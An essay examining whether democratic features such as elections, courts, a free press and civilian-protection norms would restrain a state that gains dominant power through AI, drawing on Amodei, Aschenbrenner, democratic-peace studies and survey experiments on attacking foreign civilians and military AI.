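# Which democratic features are supposed to make a dominant power's AI use safer

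## The claim that democracies would use dominant AI power more safely

Some people argue that if one country is to hold overwhelming power through artificial intelligence, it should be a democracy. They say elections, courts, legislatures, a free press and liberal values would restrain a democratic government, while a dictatorship would face little restraint. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has defended a version of this argument in three essays since 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner defended another in *Situational Awareness* (2024), after leaving OpenAI.

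A *dominant power* is a state so much stronger than the others that they cannot effectively resist or punish it. Most of the people it could harm would be *outsiders*, people who are affected by what it does but are neither its citizens nor its residents. Outsiders cannot vote there, so any protection they have from inside the country must come from a *check*, meaning any institution, person or norm that can stop a government's action or make the government worse off for taking it.

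### Why AI might produce a dominant power

A state has a *decisive strategic advantage* when its lead lets it get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. Part of the argument that AI could confer this advantage is that, once AI can do expert work, a state can run millions of copies of it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines 100 million virtual geniuses, including 10 million each for military strategy, weapons research and intelligence. AI can also help design better AI, so the leader may pull further ahead with each generation.

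Aschenbrenner compares the advantage from superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to the American-led coalition's advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition's equipment was 20 to 30 years ahead, and it destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had between 20,000 and 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a lead of months might be enough.

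Iraq had no nuclear weapons, which weakens the comparison. Aschenbrenner answers that better sensors could find hidden submarines and swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles before launch. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), is less sure and says only that nobody should count on nuclear deterrence holding. He adds that a state might take over another country through surveillance and propaganda alone, without there ever being a clear point at which to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

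The weak step in this argument is its forecast that a lead of a few years in AI would become a lead of decades in military equipment. The Gulf War shows what a gap of 20 or 30 years in equipment does on a battlefield, but it doesn't show that a short lead in AI would open one. Aschenbrenner grants that unknown limits of science and ordinary friction could slow things down. Foreigners ordinarily rely on their own state's ability to hit back or to find allies who will. If the forecast is right, a decisive strategic advantage would remove that protection, and any remaining restraint would have to come from inside the dominant power, which is why its form of government seems to matter so much.

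### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed an "entente strategy" in which a coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for advanced chips, build powerful AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. The coalition would use military superiority as a stick and, as a carrot, offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that support its strategy of promoting democracy. Eventually, even the worst adversaries would be better off accepting the offer than continuing to compete. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union fell and democracy seemed to have won.

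Amodei wants democracies to have the upper hand partly so that they can prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries. He also hopes they could provide people there with information and AI services that no dictator could block.

By January 2026 Amodei had become more worried about the democracies themselves. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors most likely to misuse AI to seize power, after the Chinese Communist Party. Existing safeguards rely on governments needing many people to carry out their orders, and AI tools need very few. He would therefore arm democracies with AI, but within limits. They could use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI strategists under heavy scrutiny, because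 he fears having too few "fingers on the button".

Nearly all of these limits apply to what a government does at home. His two examples of an existing safeguard are the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, and the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of the army for domestic policing. The exception is a proposed international taboo that would treat some kinds of mass surveillance, propaganda and offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes against humanity. This would help outsiders if someone could enforce it against a dominant power. In the same essay, he also wants democracies to use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and he sets no limit on how they do so.

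The June 2026 essay sets out terms for the entente. Members would share chips, coordinate on AI safety, defend one another and spread the economic gains. They would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards at home. Each would keep full authority over its own affairs. Amodei wants the coalition to grow until, ideally, everyone has joined, and to contain the regimes that stay out.

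The entry terms mostly cover how a government treats its own people, with very little about what members may do to anyone else. The closest they come is a requirement that autonomous weapons be subject to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers, perhaps with an off switch controlled by judges.

### Aschenbrenner's trust in checks and balances

Aschenbrenner says he favours democracy because he does not know what the right values are, not just because "our values are better". He therefore trusts arrangements that allow experiment, competition and the correction of errors. A dictator with superintelligence could end all three. Robot police that always obey would remove the risk of a coup or an uprising, and one party's idea of truth could become permanent.

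Aschenbrenner's remedy is an alliance of democracies with a comfortable lead, in which the United States enforces safety norms on the rest of the world, much as it has backed the nuclear non-proliferation regime. He expects the American government to take charge of AI development. *The Project*, a later chapter of his essay, argues that without government there would be no "sane chain of command". Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, identifies Aschenbrenner's main reason for thinking that the government would be restrained: the country's constitutional checks have lasted more than two centuries, even through "crazy technological revolutions".

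*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) supports a national project and assumes a race with China, but argues that traditional checks on power were not designed for this much concentration. It calls for new checks modelled on the nuclear chain of command.

The American constitution's 200 years are evidence that it can survive at home, but the United States' conduct abroad in those years has to be judged separately. Error correction also depends on people reporting errors. Citizens hurt by a policy complain, sue, publish and vote. Much less of that happens when all the harm falls on another continent, so mistakes there may go unnoticed even in a system that is very good at fixing them.

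### Two objections to the coalition

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who works on AI safety, thinks the race itself is the danger, whoever is running in it. If the West pursues the entente, he argues, China will almost certainly respond in kind, and both will cut corners. An arms race leaves the winner better off than the loser, but Tegmark calls this one a suicide race because both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line. He reasons that companies are closer to building AI that matches people at essentially all mental work than they are to controlling it. He would have each country license controllable AI under safety standards, as it already does with drugs and aircraft, and hold back anything more general until its makers can quantify the risk. He expects the US and China to do this out of self-interest.

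Amodei doubts that anyone could maintain such restraint, because authoritarian states would carry on if the democracies stopped, and he sees no way to enforce a deal. Denying those states chips would instead give the democracies a few years, which they could use to build more carefully. Aschenbrenner reasons similarly that nobody with a two-month lead can pause for six months to work on safety. It is hard to know whether a leader would use its lead to be careful, and a strategy of building quickly does not make that more likely.

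The dispute depends on two estimates, the chance of losing control of AI and the chance that Washington and Beijing would both hold back. If Tegmark is right about the first, no government will wield this power, and the virtues of democratic government will not matter. Comparing democracies with autocracies is useful only if the winner can control its AI.

The other objection is that most of the world would have no say. The United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 1.1 billion people, some 13 percent of humanity, and the share is still under a third with India included. A coalition of such countries would claim legitimacy because its members' citizens chose their governments, but it would set terms for billions of people who chose none of them. Not all other countries would want to join. CSIS's *A World of Blocs* describes how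 reluctant many governments in the developing world were to side with the West even against Russia's war in Ukraine. A critic in Current Affairs attacks the picture of good democracies stopping bad autocracies, and points out that the American military had just invaded a sovereign country.

Amodei can reply that the coalition is open to new members. But if a regime refused to join, its people would suffer too, for a decision they had no part in. Amodei himself says the Chinese "have no voice in the actions of their government". I do not think it follows that autocratic governments should have seats, since a seat for a dictator gives the dictator's subjects no voice either. It does follow that "democratic" describes how the coalition's members relate to their own citizens, not how the coalition relates to everyone else.

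### Better for whom?

People who prefer a democratic superpower often conflate the claim that democracies treat their own citizens better than autocracies do with the claim that they treat outsiders better. Someone can accept the first claim and still question the second, because the usual explanation for the good treatment of citizens is that they can vote, sue and organise, which outsiders mostly cannot do.

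One argument links how a state treats its own people to how it would treat outsiders. Amodei fears a global totalitarian dictatorship, in which a repressive state conquers other countries and rules them as it rules its own. Outsiders therefore have reason to care how a state treats its subjects, since conquest could make them subjects too. But democracies have also ruled people without making them citizens. Britain had an elected parliament while it governed India, and Indians elected none of its members.

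The claim about outsiders is also a comparison. A democracy could treat foreigners badly and still be the safer choice if an autocracy would treat them worse. So a democratic feature supports the claim only if it restrains how a state treats outsiders and autocracies lack it.

The features are procedures, rights and values. Procedures determine who makes decisions and who can overrule them. Rights are claims a person has against the state, no matter who governs it. Values are beliefs among citizens or officials about what nobody should do.

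| Feature | Kind | How it might protect outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Procedure | Voters remove leaders who start cruel or costly wars |
| Legislative control of war and intelligence | Procedure | Members refuse money or authority |
| Courts | Procedure that enforces rights | Judges halt unlawful action |
| Legal rights that reach abroad | Right | Foreign victims can bring a claim |
| Free press and whistleblowing | Right | Publication exposes secret harm |
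| Professional officers and legal advisers | Value, with legal backing | They object to unlawful orders or refuse them |
| Public belief that killing civilians is wrong | Value | Leaders expect anger if they do it |
| Aversion to nuclear weapons | Value | Leaders rule out their use in advance |

One kind of democratic feature can exist without the others. Elections transmit voters' wishes to the government, even when voters want to harm foreigners. An officer in a dictatorship may believe as firmly as any democrat that massacring civilians is wrong. A legal right doesn't protect someone whose case no judge will hear.

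### Four conditions for a working check

A check protects outsiders only if someone learns of the harm, cares about it, has the power to act on it, and can act in time. If each condition held 70 percent of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold only 24 percent of the time. In practice they are not independent, since people who care go looking for information, but the check still fails if any one condition is missing.

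In an invented case, the dominant power's intelligence agency secretly uses AI to shut down a foreign city's electricity grid in January. The power stays off for nine days, hospital generators run out of fuel, and several hundred people die. The government denies any involvement.

Voters can't stop an attack they don't know about. If they find out later, they may not care enough to object, because the dead are strangers to them and officials will say the attack prevented something worse. The next election may also be two years away.

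Suppose that relatives of the dead gather enough evidence to sue in the dominant power's courts. The judge knows about the harm and may be appalled by it, but may well lack the power to act if the law gives foreigners abroad no claim or leaves such operations to the executive.

A few members of the legislature's intelligence committee might get a secret briefing. Some of them care, and the legislature as a whole can cut off funds. But the attack took minutes and the briefing came afterwards, too late to prevent it. Secrecy rules also stop those members from telling the colleagues whose votes they would need.

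A newspaper reporter gets hold of the story eight months later. The reporter knows and cares, but has no power to stop or punish anyone. The reporter can meet the first condition for everyone else by informing them, but the story's effect then depends on what voters, judges and legislators do.

If an autocracy had carried out the same attack, foreign reporters might still have exposed it, but few people at home could safely have read the story and acted on it. In this case, most of the democratic advantage comes after publication, which is too late for the city that was attacked but can still protect the next one. Leaders who expect exposure may also hold back from attacking, so a check can prevent harm without anyone having to use it. For that to happen, they must believe that exposure would have consequences for them, and the consequence an elected leader has most reason to fear is losing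 office.

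## Elections and the record of democracies in war

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant made the classic argument that leaders who answer to their citizens will avoid war. Citizens who must consent to a war will hesitate, he wrote, because they would be "calling down on themselves all the miseries of war". They would have to fight it, pay for it themselves, repair the damage and take on the debt. A monarch who treats the state as his property can declare war for trivial reasons and carry on hunting and giving banquets.

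In Kant's argument, citizens refuse war because of what they would suffer themselves. They need not care about anyone on the other side, so foreigners are safe only as long as the citizens themselves would suffer from war. This is weak protection against a dominant power, because voters who expect a war as one-sided as the Gulf War have little self-interested reason to refuse it.

### Pairs of democracies and everyone else

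Political scientists have compared Kant's idea with the historical record and found a narrower pattern than his argument predicts. Democracies almost never fight wars against each other, a finding known as the *democratic peace*. Hegre (2014) reviewed the research in *Democracy and Armed Conflict* and concluded that the finding largely holds up.

The broader claim that democracies are more peaceful toward everyone has much weaker support. Tomz and Weeks (2013) point out in *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* that democracies have historically avoided war mainly with one another, whereas they would be peaceful in general if voters simply disliked the costs of war.

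If the broader claim were true, a democratic dominant power would be safer for all outsiders, but the narrower finding covers only people in other democracies. People living under an autocracy mostly did not choose their government and can't replace it, yet its form affects how likely a democracy is to fight their country. For Amodei's coalition, the finding is reassuring about relations between members, but not about their relations with countries outside it.

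Even the narrower finding could have a cause other than democracy. Researchers have suggested that capitalism, settled borders or similar political systems keep the peace, and that democracy tends to accompany them. Imai and Lo (2021), in *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace*, calculated that a hidden cause would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs to remove the correlation. By their measure, the correlation is at least five times as robust as the one between smoking and lung cancer. It is therefore very unlikely to be spurious, though this doesn't show which part of democracy matters.

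Causation might also run the other way, with war destroying democracy. Benmelech and Monteiro's *War and Democratic Backsliding* (2026) used data on all conflicts since 1948 and found that the start of a conflict causes a large and lasting decline in democracy, partly through censorship and purges of judges. But they found the decline only in some kinds of conflict, such as civil wars and a country's first conflict, so this effect probably can't explain why established democracies don't fight each other.

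### Why democracies might not fight each other

Zeev Maoz and Bruce Russett compared two explanations in 1993 for why democracies rarely fight each other. According to the normative explanation, politicians in a democracy get used to compromise because people who lose a political fight survive to compete again. They extend the habit to countries that they expect to return it. They don't expect compromise from a dictator who rules by force, so they feel free to treat a dictatorship differently.

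The institutional explanation is that delay and openness make war between democracies less likely. Except in an emergency, a democratic leader who wants a war has to win over the public, the legislature, the bureaucracy and the main interest groups, and much of this happens in the open. When two democracies quarrel, each can see that the other is unlikely to launch a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to strike first and both have time to negotiate. An autocracy can prepare in secret, so a democracy facing one may treat the crisis as an emergency and skip the usual steps.

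James Fearon added an explanation based on *audience costs*, the political damage a leader suffers for breaking a public commitment. If voters will punish a leader for backing down, other governments have more reason to believe that leader's threats. This reduces the number of wars that start because one side mistakes the other's resolve for a bluff.

Much of this depends on the two sides being able to hurt each other. A dominant power already has little fear of surprise attack. Believable threats may prevent wars, but a weak country that gives in to a threat is still coerced. The dominant power would still need to win over its legislature and might keep its habit of compromise, but under the normative explanation, that habit applies only to other self-governing peoples.

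Sebastian Rosato's *The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (2003) disputed both main explanations for peace between democracies. If democracies carried their norms abroad, Rosato argued, they would not have fought so many colonial wars, and the United States would not have worked to bring down elected governments during the Cold War. Rosato also argued that democratic institutions do little to restrain leaders, because the burden of most wars falls on a small part of the population and leaders can often rouse or mislead the public. Rosato doubted that elected leaders are more accountable for lost wars than autocrats, who may face exile, prison or death.

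Michael Doyle replied in 2005 that representative institutions, liberal norms and economic ties keep the peace only in combination, so showing that one of them fails on its own proves little. Branislav Slantchev and colleagues objected that the theory is about probabilities, which a list of exceptions can't refute. Both replies help defend the finding about pairs of democracies. But they give little reason to think that democracy protects people like those in Rosato's examples, and Doyle has long argued that liberal states can be aggressive toward non-liberal ones.

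### Which part of democracy does the work

Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell (2018), in *Reassessing the Democratic Peace*, tried to separate the features of democracy from one another. They used ratings by more than 2,600 experts, covering 173 countries from 1900 to 2010, to score each country in each year on five features: electoral accountability (clean, multiparty elections with universal suffrage), legislative constraints on the executive, judicial constraints, media freedom and participation in civil society. They then checked every pair of states in every year, over 540,000 observations, for the start of a military dispute that killed at least one person. Their controls included military strength, population, distance and recent conflict.

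For each feature, they estimated an equation of this form:

log odds of a deadly dispute = b₁ × (stronger state's score) + b₂ × (weaker state's score) + b₃ × (the two scores multiplied together) + controls

A negative b₃ means that the risk falls when both states score high, as the democratic peace predicts. Hegre and colleagues found a negative b₃ for all five features.

For outsiders living under autocracies, b₁ is more important. If the weaker state's score is zero, the second and third terms are zero, and b₁ gives the change in risk as the stronger state becomes more democratic. For elections, b₁ was positive, so a strong state with free elections was more likely than a strong autocracy to have a deadly dispute with a weak and fully autocratic state. The pattern was similar for the other four features. These results don't support the idea that elections in a strong state protect people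 who live under weak autocracies. They also don't show that the democracies started the disputes or were in the wrong, and the measure counts a single death at a border the same as a world war.

The researchers also compared how well each feature accounts for conflict. The first column of numbers below measures how well the model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. The second shows the model's average squared error when predicting disputes between pairs of states not used to fit it. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

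| Feature in the model | Fit (AIC) | Prediction error (Brier score) |
|---|---|---|
| Electoral accountability | 5945.7 | 0.0659 |
| Legislative constraints | 5917.9 | 0.0645 |
| Judicial constraints | 5882.2 | 0.0637 |
| Media freedom | 5876.4 | 0.0638 |
| Civil society participation | 5854.5 | 0.0629 |
| All five together | 5808.3 | 0.0618 |

Elections do worst on both measures. When Hegre and colleagues put all five features into one model, elections had no detectable effect of their own. Media freedom lost most of its explanatory power, legislative and judicial constraints kept some, and civil society kept the most. Hegre and colleagues suggest that elections did worse partly because voters can act only every few years, while protesters, judges and legislators can act at any time.

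The published version of the study, *Civil Society and the Democratic Peace* (Hegre, Bernhard and Teorell, 2020), again found that civil society is the strongest and most consistent predictor of peace between two states. It also found that elections and an active civil society have a greater effect together. That makes sense if leaders fear protest mainly because an election is coming.

This ranking is fairly fragile. The best single feature predicts only about 5 percent better than the worst. The features tend to occur together (in 2010 every pair of scores had a correlation of at least 0.77), which makes it hard to separate their effects. Elections may also matter indirectly, since a governing party that expects to lose power one day has a reason to want independent courts. The civil society score is also very broad. It includes how often policymakers consult organised groups, how far those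 groups influence the choice of candidates, and how much women take part. When the researchers removed those three parts, civil society's predictive advantage over elections shrank by about two thirds.

Women's participation may matter in its own right. Trager (2024) argues in *The Suffragist Peace* that the spread of votes for women, and not just the rise of democracy, caused the democratic peace. American surveys have long found women less willing than men to support the use of force. However, Hegre and colleagues found that the extent of suffrage had no independent effect on peace, though their measure covers the right to vote in general, not women's suffrage alone.

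Some autocracies have some of these features too. Dictatorships have often held elections with universal suffrage, though the elections weren't free. In 2010 Iran's legislature placed strong checks on the executive, even though the country had limited electoral accountability. Jessica Weeks found in 2008 that single-party regimes behave in crises much as if they faced audience costs. In the model with all five features, Britain's predicted risk of a deadly dispute in 2010 was about twice as high with North Korea as with Myanmar, while in a model based on elections alone the two risks were about equal. So the case for a democratic superpower partly depends on which autocracy would otherwise be dominant.

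Democracies also differ from one another. Potter and Baum, in *Information, Popular Constraint, and the Democratic Peace*, argue that voters can restrain a leader only if they hear about foreign policy failures, which leaders want to hide. An opposition party has to expose the failures, and the media have to report them to the public. Potter and Baum tested this on conflicts that states initiated between 1965 and 2006, using the number of political parties as a stand-in for the strength of the opposition.

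Baum and Potter's *War and Democratic Constraint* (2015) finds that democracies with many parties and wide access to mass media were less likely to get into conflicts than democracies with two parties and limited media access. The two features seem to work only in combination. When a country with many parties started a military dispute, the target was less likely to respond with force if more people in the initiating country had television. Television made no difference when the initiating country had few parties. Targets probably responded with force less often because they took threats from better-informed democracies more seriously, which would do little to reassure the countries being threatened.

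On this account, the United States is not well suited to being a restrained superpower, because it has plenty of media but only two large parties. An opposition party also has most to gain from exposing a failure, and it has much less to criticize after a quick, easy victory over a foreign country, even if that country's people suffered badly.

### Whom voters are willing to attack

Tomz and Weeks looked for the cause of the democratic peace in voters' attitudes toward particular countries. In experiments published in 2013, people in the United States and Britain read about an unnamed country that was close to building a nuclear weapon. Half the descriptions, randomly assigned, called the country a democracy. Those who read that it was a democracy were clearly less willing to support military strikes. They thought it less threatening and had more moral objections to attacking it.

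The result seems to hold in several countries. Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, repeated this experiment and three others in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the United States, and mostly found the same results. But all seven countries are democracies, so these experiments can't show whether citizens of autocracies are just as reluctant to attack a democracy, or more reluctant to attack another autocracy.

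In another study, published in 2020, Tomz and Weeks varied the target's human rights record. Researchers repeated that experiment with 4,002 American adults in September 2023. They described a democracy, half as strong militarily as the United States, that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. When the country respected human rights, 37.3 percent of respondents favoured attacking its nuclear sites. When it imprisoned or tortured some of its citizens for their beliefs, 47.9 percent did. The gap was no smaller when the country had a military alliance with the United States. The country held elections in every version, so the difference came from how it treated people rather than how it chose its leaders.

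Voters therefore do have moral views about foreigners, which is more than Kant's argument assumed, but those views can put some foreigners in more danger. Americans are about 11 percentage points more willing to attack the kind of country that holds political prisoners. Many who favour attacking may want to help the prisoners, but the bombs could still kill them. Respecting human rights gives a country only limited protection, since more than a third of respondents would have attacked a democracy that did so. These questions concerned strikes on nuclear sites, and people may answer differently when they know that civilians will die.

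Some of this sympathy for democracies might be racial. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025), in *Separate but Unequal*, argue that Americans who read the word "democracy" picture a mostly white country and are reluctant to attack it for that reason. If so, Americans could be much less reluctant to attack a democracy with a mostly non-white population.

In *Race, Democracy, and Public Support for War*, Tomz and Weeks (2025) reply that this theory holds only if the word "democracy" makes people think of a white population and thinking of a white population makes them less willing to attack. The racial part of the effect is the product of these two links, so it is zero if either link is zero. They went back to an earlier survey in which people had described the imagined country in their own words, and found no mention of skin colour among hundreds of answers. In the experiments by Rathbun, Parker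 and Pomeroy, respondents were not significantly more willing to attack a mostly non-white country, and they were still less willing to attack democracies when they knew the population's race. People do guess "white" more often for a democracy when a survey asks them directly, so the first link may be real, but the evidence for the second is poor.

### A record without a dominant power

Almost everything known about democracies and war comes from a world in which strong states had rivals that could retaliate. Hegre and colleagues measured military strength by averaging a state's shares of the world's population, urban population, energy use, iron and steel production, military spending and armed forces. The highest value in their data is about 38 percent, for the United States in 1945. Even then, the Soviet Union had an enormous army in the middle of Europe, and it tested an atomic bomb four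 years later.

The closest historical parallels to dominance are probably the colonial wars, in which industrial states fought people who had little chance of resisting them. Britain and France fought many such wars under elected parliaments. Most of these wars are missing from the data, which record disputes between recognised states. Such studies would also miss much of what a dominant power might do in future, because a country that knows it will lose may give in before anyone is killed, and researchers would count that as a year of peace.

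## Voters' tolerance for killing foreign civilians

The surveys about bombing nuclear sites didn't specify who would die. Other experiments do, and people in them usually have to choose between the lives of foreign civilians and those of their own soldiers. These experiments test how firmly voters believe in *noncombatant immunity*, the rule that armies must not deliberately attack civilians. If voters hold that belief, their elected leaders have a reason to spare foreign civilians even when nobody abroad can retaliate.

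### Hiroshima moved to Iran

Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017) recreated President Truman's 1945 choice in a modern setting. In July 2015, a representative sample of Americans read an invented news story in which Iran responds to American sanctions by attacking an aircraft carrier and killing 2,403 people, the death toll at Pearl Harbor. American air strikes destroy Iran's air force and nuclear facilities, but Iran refuses to surrender. An invasion then stalls after 10,000 American soldiers have died.

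Respondents chose between ending the war by marching on Tehran, where another 20,000 American soldiers would die, and bombing the city of Mashhad, which would deliberately kill civilians to shock the government into surrendering. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* (The National Interest, 2017) gives the results for three groups, each of which read about a different kind of bombing. The third column shows the number of civilian deaths per American soldier saved.

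| Bombing | Iranian civilians killed | Civilians killed per soldier saved | Preferred the bombing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 100,000 | 5 | 67% |
| Nuclear | 100,000 | 5 | 55.6% |
| Nuclear | 2 million | 100 | 47.7% |

Anyone who considered only these deaths and still preferred the deadliest strike must have valued one American soldier's life above the lives of 100 Iranian civilians. But it's doubtful that many people were weighing lives this way, because multiplying the civilian deaths by 20 reduced support for the nuclear strike by only 8 percentage points. If everyone had been, nearly half would have valued a soldier above 100 civilians and only about 8 percent would have valued one at between 5 and 100, which would be a strange distribution. Some may also have assumed that a long ground war would kill many Iranian civilians anyway, in which case they were accepting fewer additional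 civilian deaths for each soldier saved.

Revenge was probably part of the reason people supported the strike. Another version of the scenario added a peace deal that would have saved the same soldiers without killing anyone in Mashhad. Under the deal, Iran's supreme leader would give up political power but remain a spiritual leader and escape prosecution. Preble (2017), in *How Americans Feel About Going to (Nuclear) War*, reports that 41.1 percent took the deal and 40.3 percent still preferred the nuclear strike on 100,000 civilians.

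A large majority of those who favoured nuclear strikes said the Iranian people were partly responsible because they had not overthrown their government, according to Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017). This is some evidence against the idea that a democracy would protect people who live under dictators.

The story also gives Americans an unusually strong grievance. Preble suspected that they would be less willing to kill civilians in a war their country had started. Consistent with that guess, 77 percent of Americans opposed killing civilians in a later survey about a preventive attack on North Korea, as the political scientist Charli Carpenter points out in *Americans "Shockingly Willing to Kill Civilians"?*, on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. So voters may restrain an unprovoked attack much more than retaliation. How much that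 helps outsiders depends on whether voters can tell the two apart.

Americans are not unusual among democratic publics. Dill, Sagan and Valentino, in *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), ran a similar experiment in four countries and found Israelis the most hawkish, the French and Americans about equal, and the British the least willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians. In every country, a majority or close to it would support using nuclear weapons if they worked better than conventional ones. Support fell as civilian deaths rose, so respondents gave foreign lives some weight, but few seemed to treat killing civilians as absolutely forbidden.

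### How many soldiers are at risk

In *Virtuous violence from the war room to death row*, Slovic, Mertz and colleagues (2020) used the Iran scenario to find out who supports such strikes. People who favoured harsh policies at home, such as the death penalty and strict limits on immigration, were more likely to choose the nuclear option. They also tended to see the victims as distant and less than fully human.

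*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports that Slovic's team ran the scenario again in autumn 2024 with 2,957 American adults, varying how many soldiers would die if the ground war continued. About one in seven respondents preferred a nuclear strike when the story gave no figure for American deaths. More than one in five did when the figure was 100, although the strike would kill 1,000 civilians for each soldier saved in one version and 20,000 in the other. At 40,000 American deaths, 50 percent preferred a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, and 35.9 percent preferred one that would kill 2 million.

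Overall support was far lower than in 2015, and about 70 percent of all choices were for continuing the ground war. Even with 40,000 soldiers at risk, support for the smaller strike was below Sagan and Valentino's figure for 20,000. The 2024 respondents were paid online volunteers, mostly well educated, whereas the 2015 sample was representative, so the difference needn't mean Americans have changed their minds.

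Most people refused, usually for one of two reasons. Researchers sorted 2,422 of the respondents' written explanations by theme. Among people who chose to continue the ground war, about 46 percent wrote mainly that killing innocent people is wrong or violates humanitarian principles. Another 35 percent wrote mainly that one nuclear attack would invite others. The moral objection should apply just as much to a dominant power, but the fear of inviting other attacks might not, because a dominant power could expect to stop them.

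Republicans were also about twice as likely as Democrats to choose the smaller strike (43.5 percent to 20.6 percent), but the parties hardly differed among people with equally punitive views on domestic issues. A president whose supporters are mostly punitive therefore has less reason to fear losing their support over such a strike. Women were more likely than men to choose a nuclear strike whenever the story gave a number of American deaths, and less likely when it didn't. This complicates the argument that women's votes made democracies peaceful. Women may generally be more reluctant than men to go to war but more willing to kill foreigners to save soldiers once a war is under way.

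The team also tested how much the list of options affects support. People who had first seen only the strike that would kill 2 million later chose again, with the strike that would kill 100,000 added. Total support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 percent. One respondent described the smaller strike as "kind of like a bargain". In a real war the government largely decides which options the public hears about, so it could win support for a terrible plan by also telling people about a worse one.

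### Reminders of the laws of war

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, dispute that Americans care so little about foreign civilians. They repeated the question about conventional bombing, the version with the highest support in 2015, and told some respondents about the Geneva Conventions, the treaties that protect civilians in war. With this information, most people no longer preferred to bomb the city.

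Carpenter also blames the design of the original experiment, which forced people to choose between two terrible options and worded the choice in a way that favoured bombing. After Carpenter and Montgomery corrected for the wording in the repeat study, only a minority preferred to target civilians, and only 12 percent of that minority gave vengeful reasons. Carpenter argues that human rights groups and generals would bring up the Geneva Conventions in a real crisis, so surveys that leave out the law will overstate support for targeting civilians.

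Sagan and Valentino replied in *Does the Noncombatant Immunity Norm Have Stopping Power?*, an exchange between the two pairs of researchers. They repeated their conclusion that Americans' commitment to noncombatant immunity is "shallow" and noted that they had already called for research on ways to blunt the public's instincts. Reminding people of the law seems to be one such way, so the two sets of results are compatible. Many people hold the norm but don't apply it until someone brings it up.

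The remaining disagreement is about what voters would hear during a war. Critics would cite the law, as Carpenter says, but government lawyers would probably respond that the city contained military targets or that the attack would save lives overall. A reminder of the law that works in a survey might have much less effect once an official has contradicted it.

Voters do care whether other countries' armies obey the laws of war. In an experiment in France, Britain and the United States, people read about a foreign government fighting rebels. Average approval of the fighters, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.35 to 0.40 when respondents were not told that the fighters obeyed the laws of war, and about 0.55 to 0.60 when they were. Respondents were also more willing to help law-abiding fighters, usually with economic aid, though support for sending troops stayed low.

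A democratic dominant power's voters might object to funding a foreign army that massacres civilians, which could protect some outsiders from the power's clients. Objections from a funder's voters offer much less protection from the dominant power's own forces, which by definition don't need foreign help. Foreign publics may not even strongly condemn those forces. Schwartz (2024) argues that people would not strongly disapprove if an allied country used nuclear weapons.

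### Opinion on military AI in democracies and China

None of these experiments included an autocracy, but research on military AI offers a limited comparison. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States.

Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1 (not at all appropriate) to 7 (completely appropriate). Three were non-lethal: finding supply routes in satellite images, recommending evacuation routes and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The other three were identifying targets for air strikes, suggesting attacks during combat, and a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. These are the average ratings in seven of the countries:

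| Country | All six uses | Identifying air strike targets | Destroying enemy units without human intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 5.41 | 4.98 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 5.38 | 5.06 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 5.22 | 4.87 |
| Italy | 5.00 | 5.04 | 4.65 |
| United States | 4.88 | 4.85 | 4.31 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 4.93 | 4.22 |
| Britain | 4.61 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The fully autonomous weapon was the least popular use in all nine countries, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the scale, only in Britain. Americans agreed strongly that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, with an average of 6.05 out of 7, yet their average rating for a weapon that does this was slightly favourable. As with noncombatant immunity, people support the principle more strongly than they apply it.

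General optimism about AI predicted support for its military use better than anything else Jungherr and colleagues measured. People who worried more about AI were, if anything, slightly more supportive, perhaps because they expected rival countries to use it. So growing public fear of AI might not lead voters to restrain their own military.

Taiwan is a democracy, and its averages are almost the same as China's, so the table is weak evidence that people in an autocracy are more comfortable with AI weapons. Only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers was between countries, and the rest was between people in the same country. Nearly half of the variation between countries disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, sex, education and individual views, such as optimism about AI and attitudes to military force. Chinese respondents were especially optimistic about AI.

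The averages are also hard to compare. Statistical checks suggested that people in different countries use the six-item scale somewhat differently, so the same score may not mean the same level of support. In France, 28.5 percent of people said they couldn't assess any of the six uses, compared with 6.6 percent in China. People who gave no rating tended to object more to lethal autonomous weapons, so the French averages probably overstate French support. Some Chinese respondents may also have been wary of criticising their army, and results from China alone can't represent autocracies in general.

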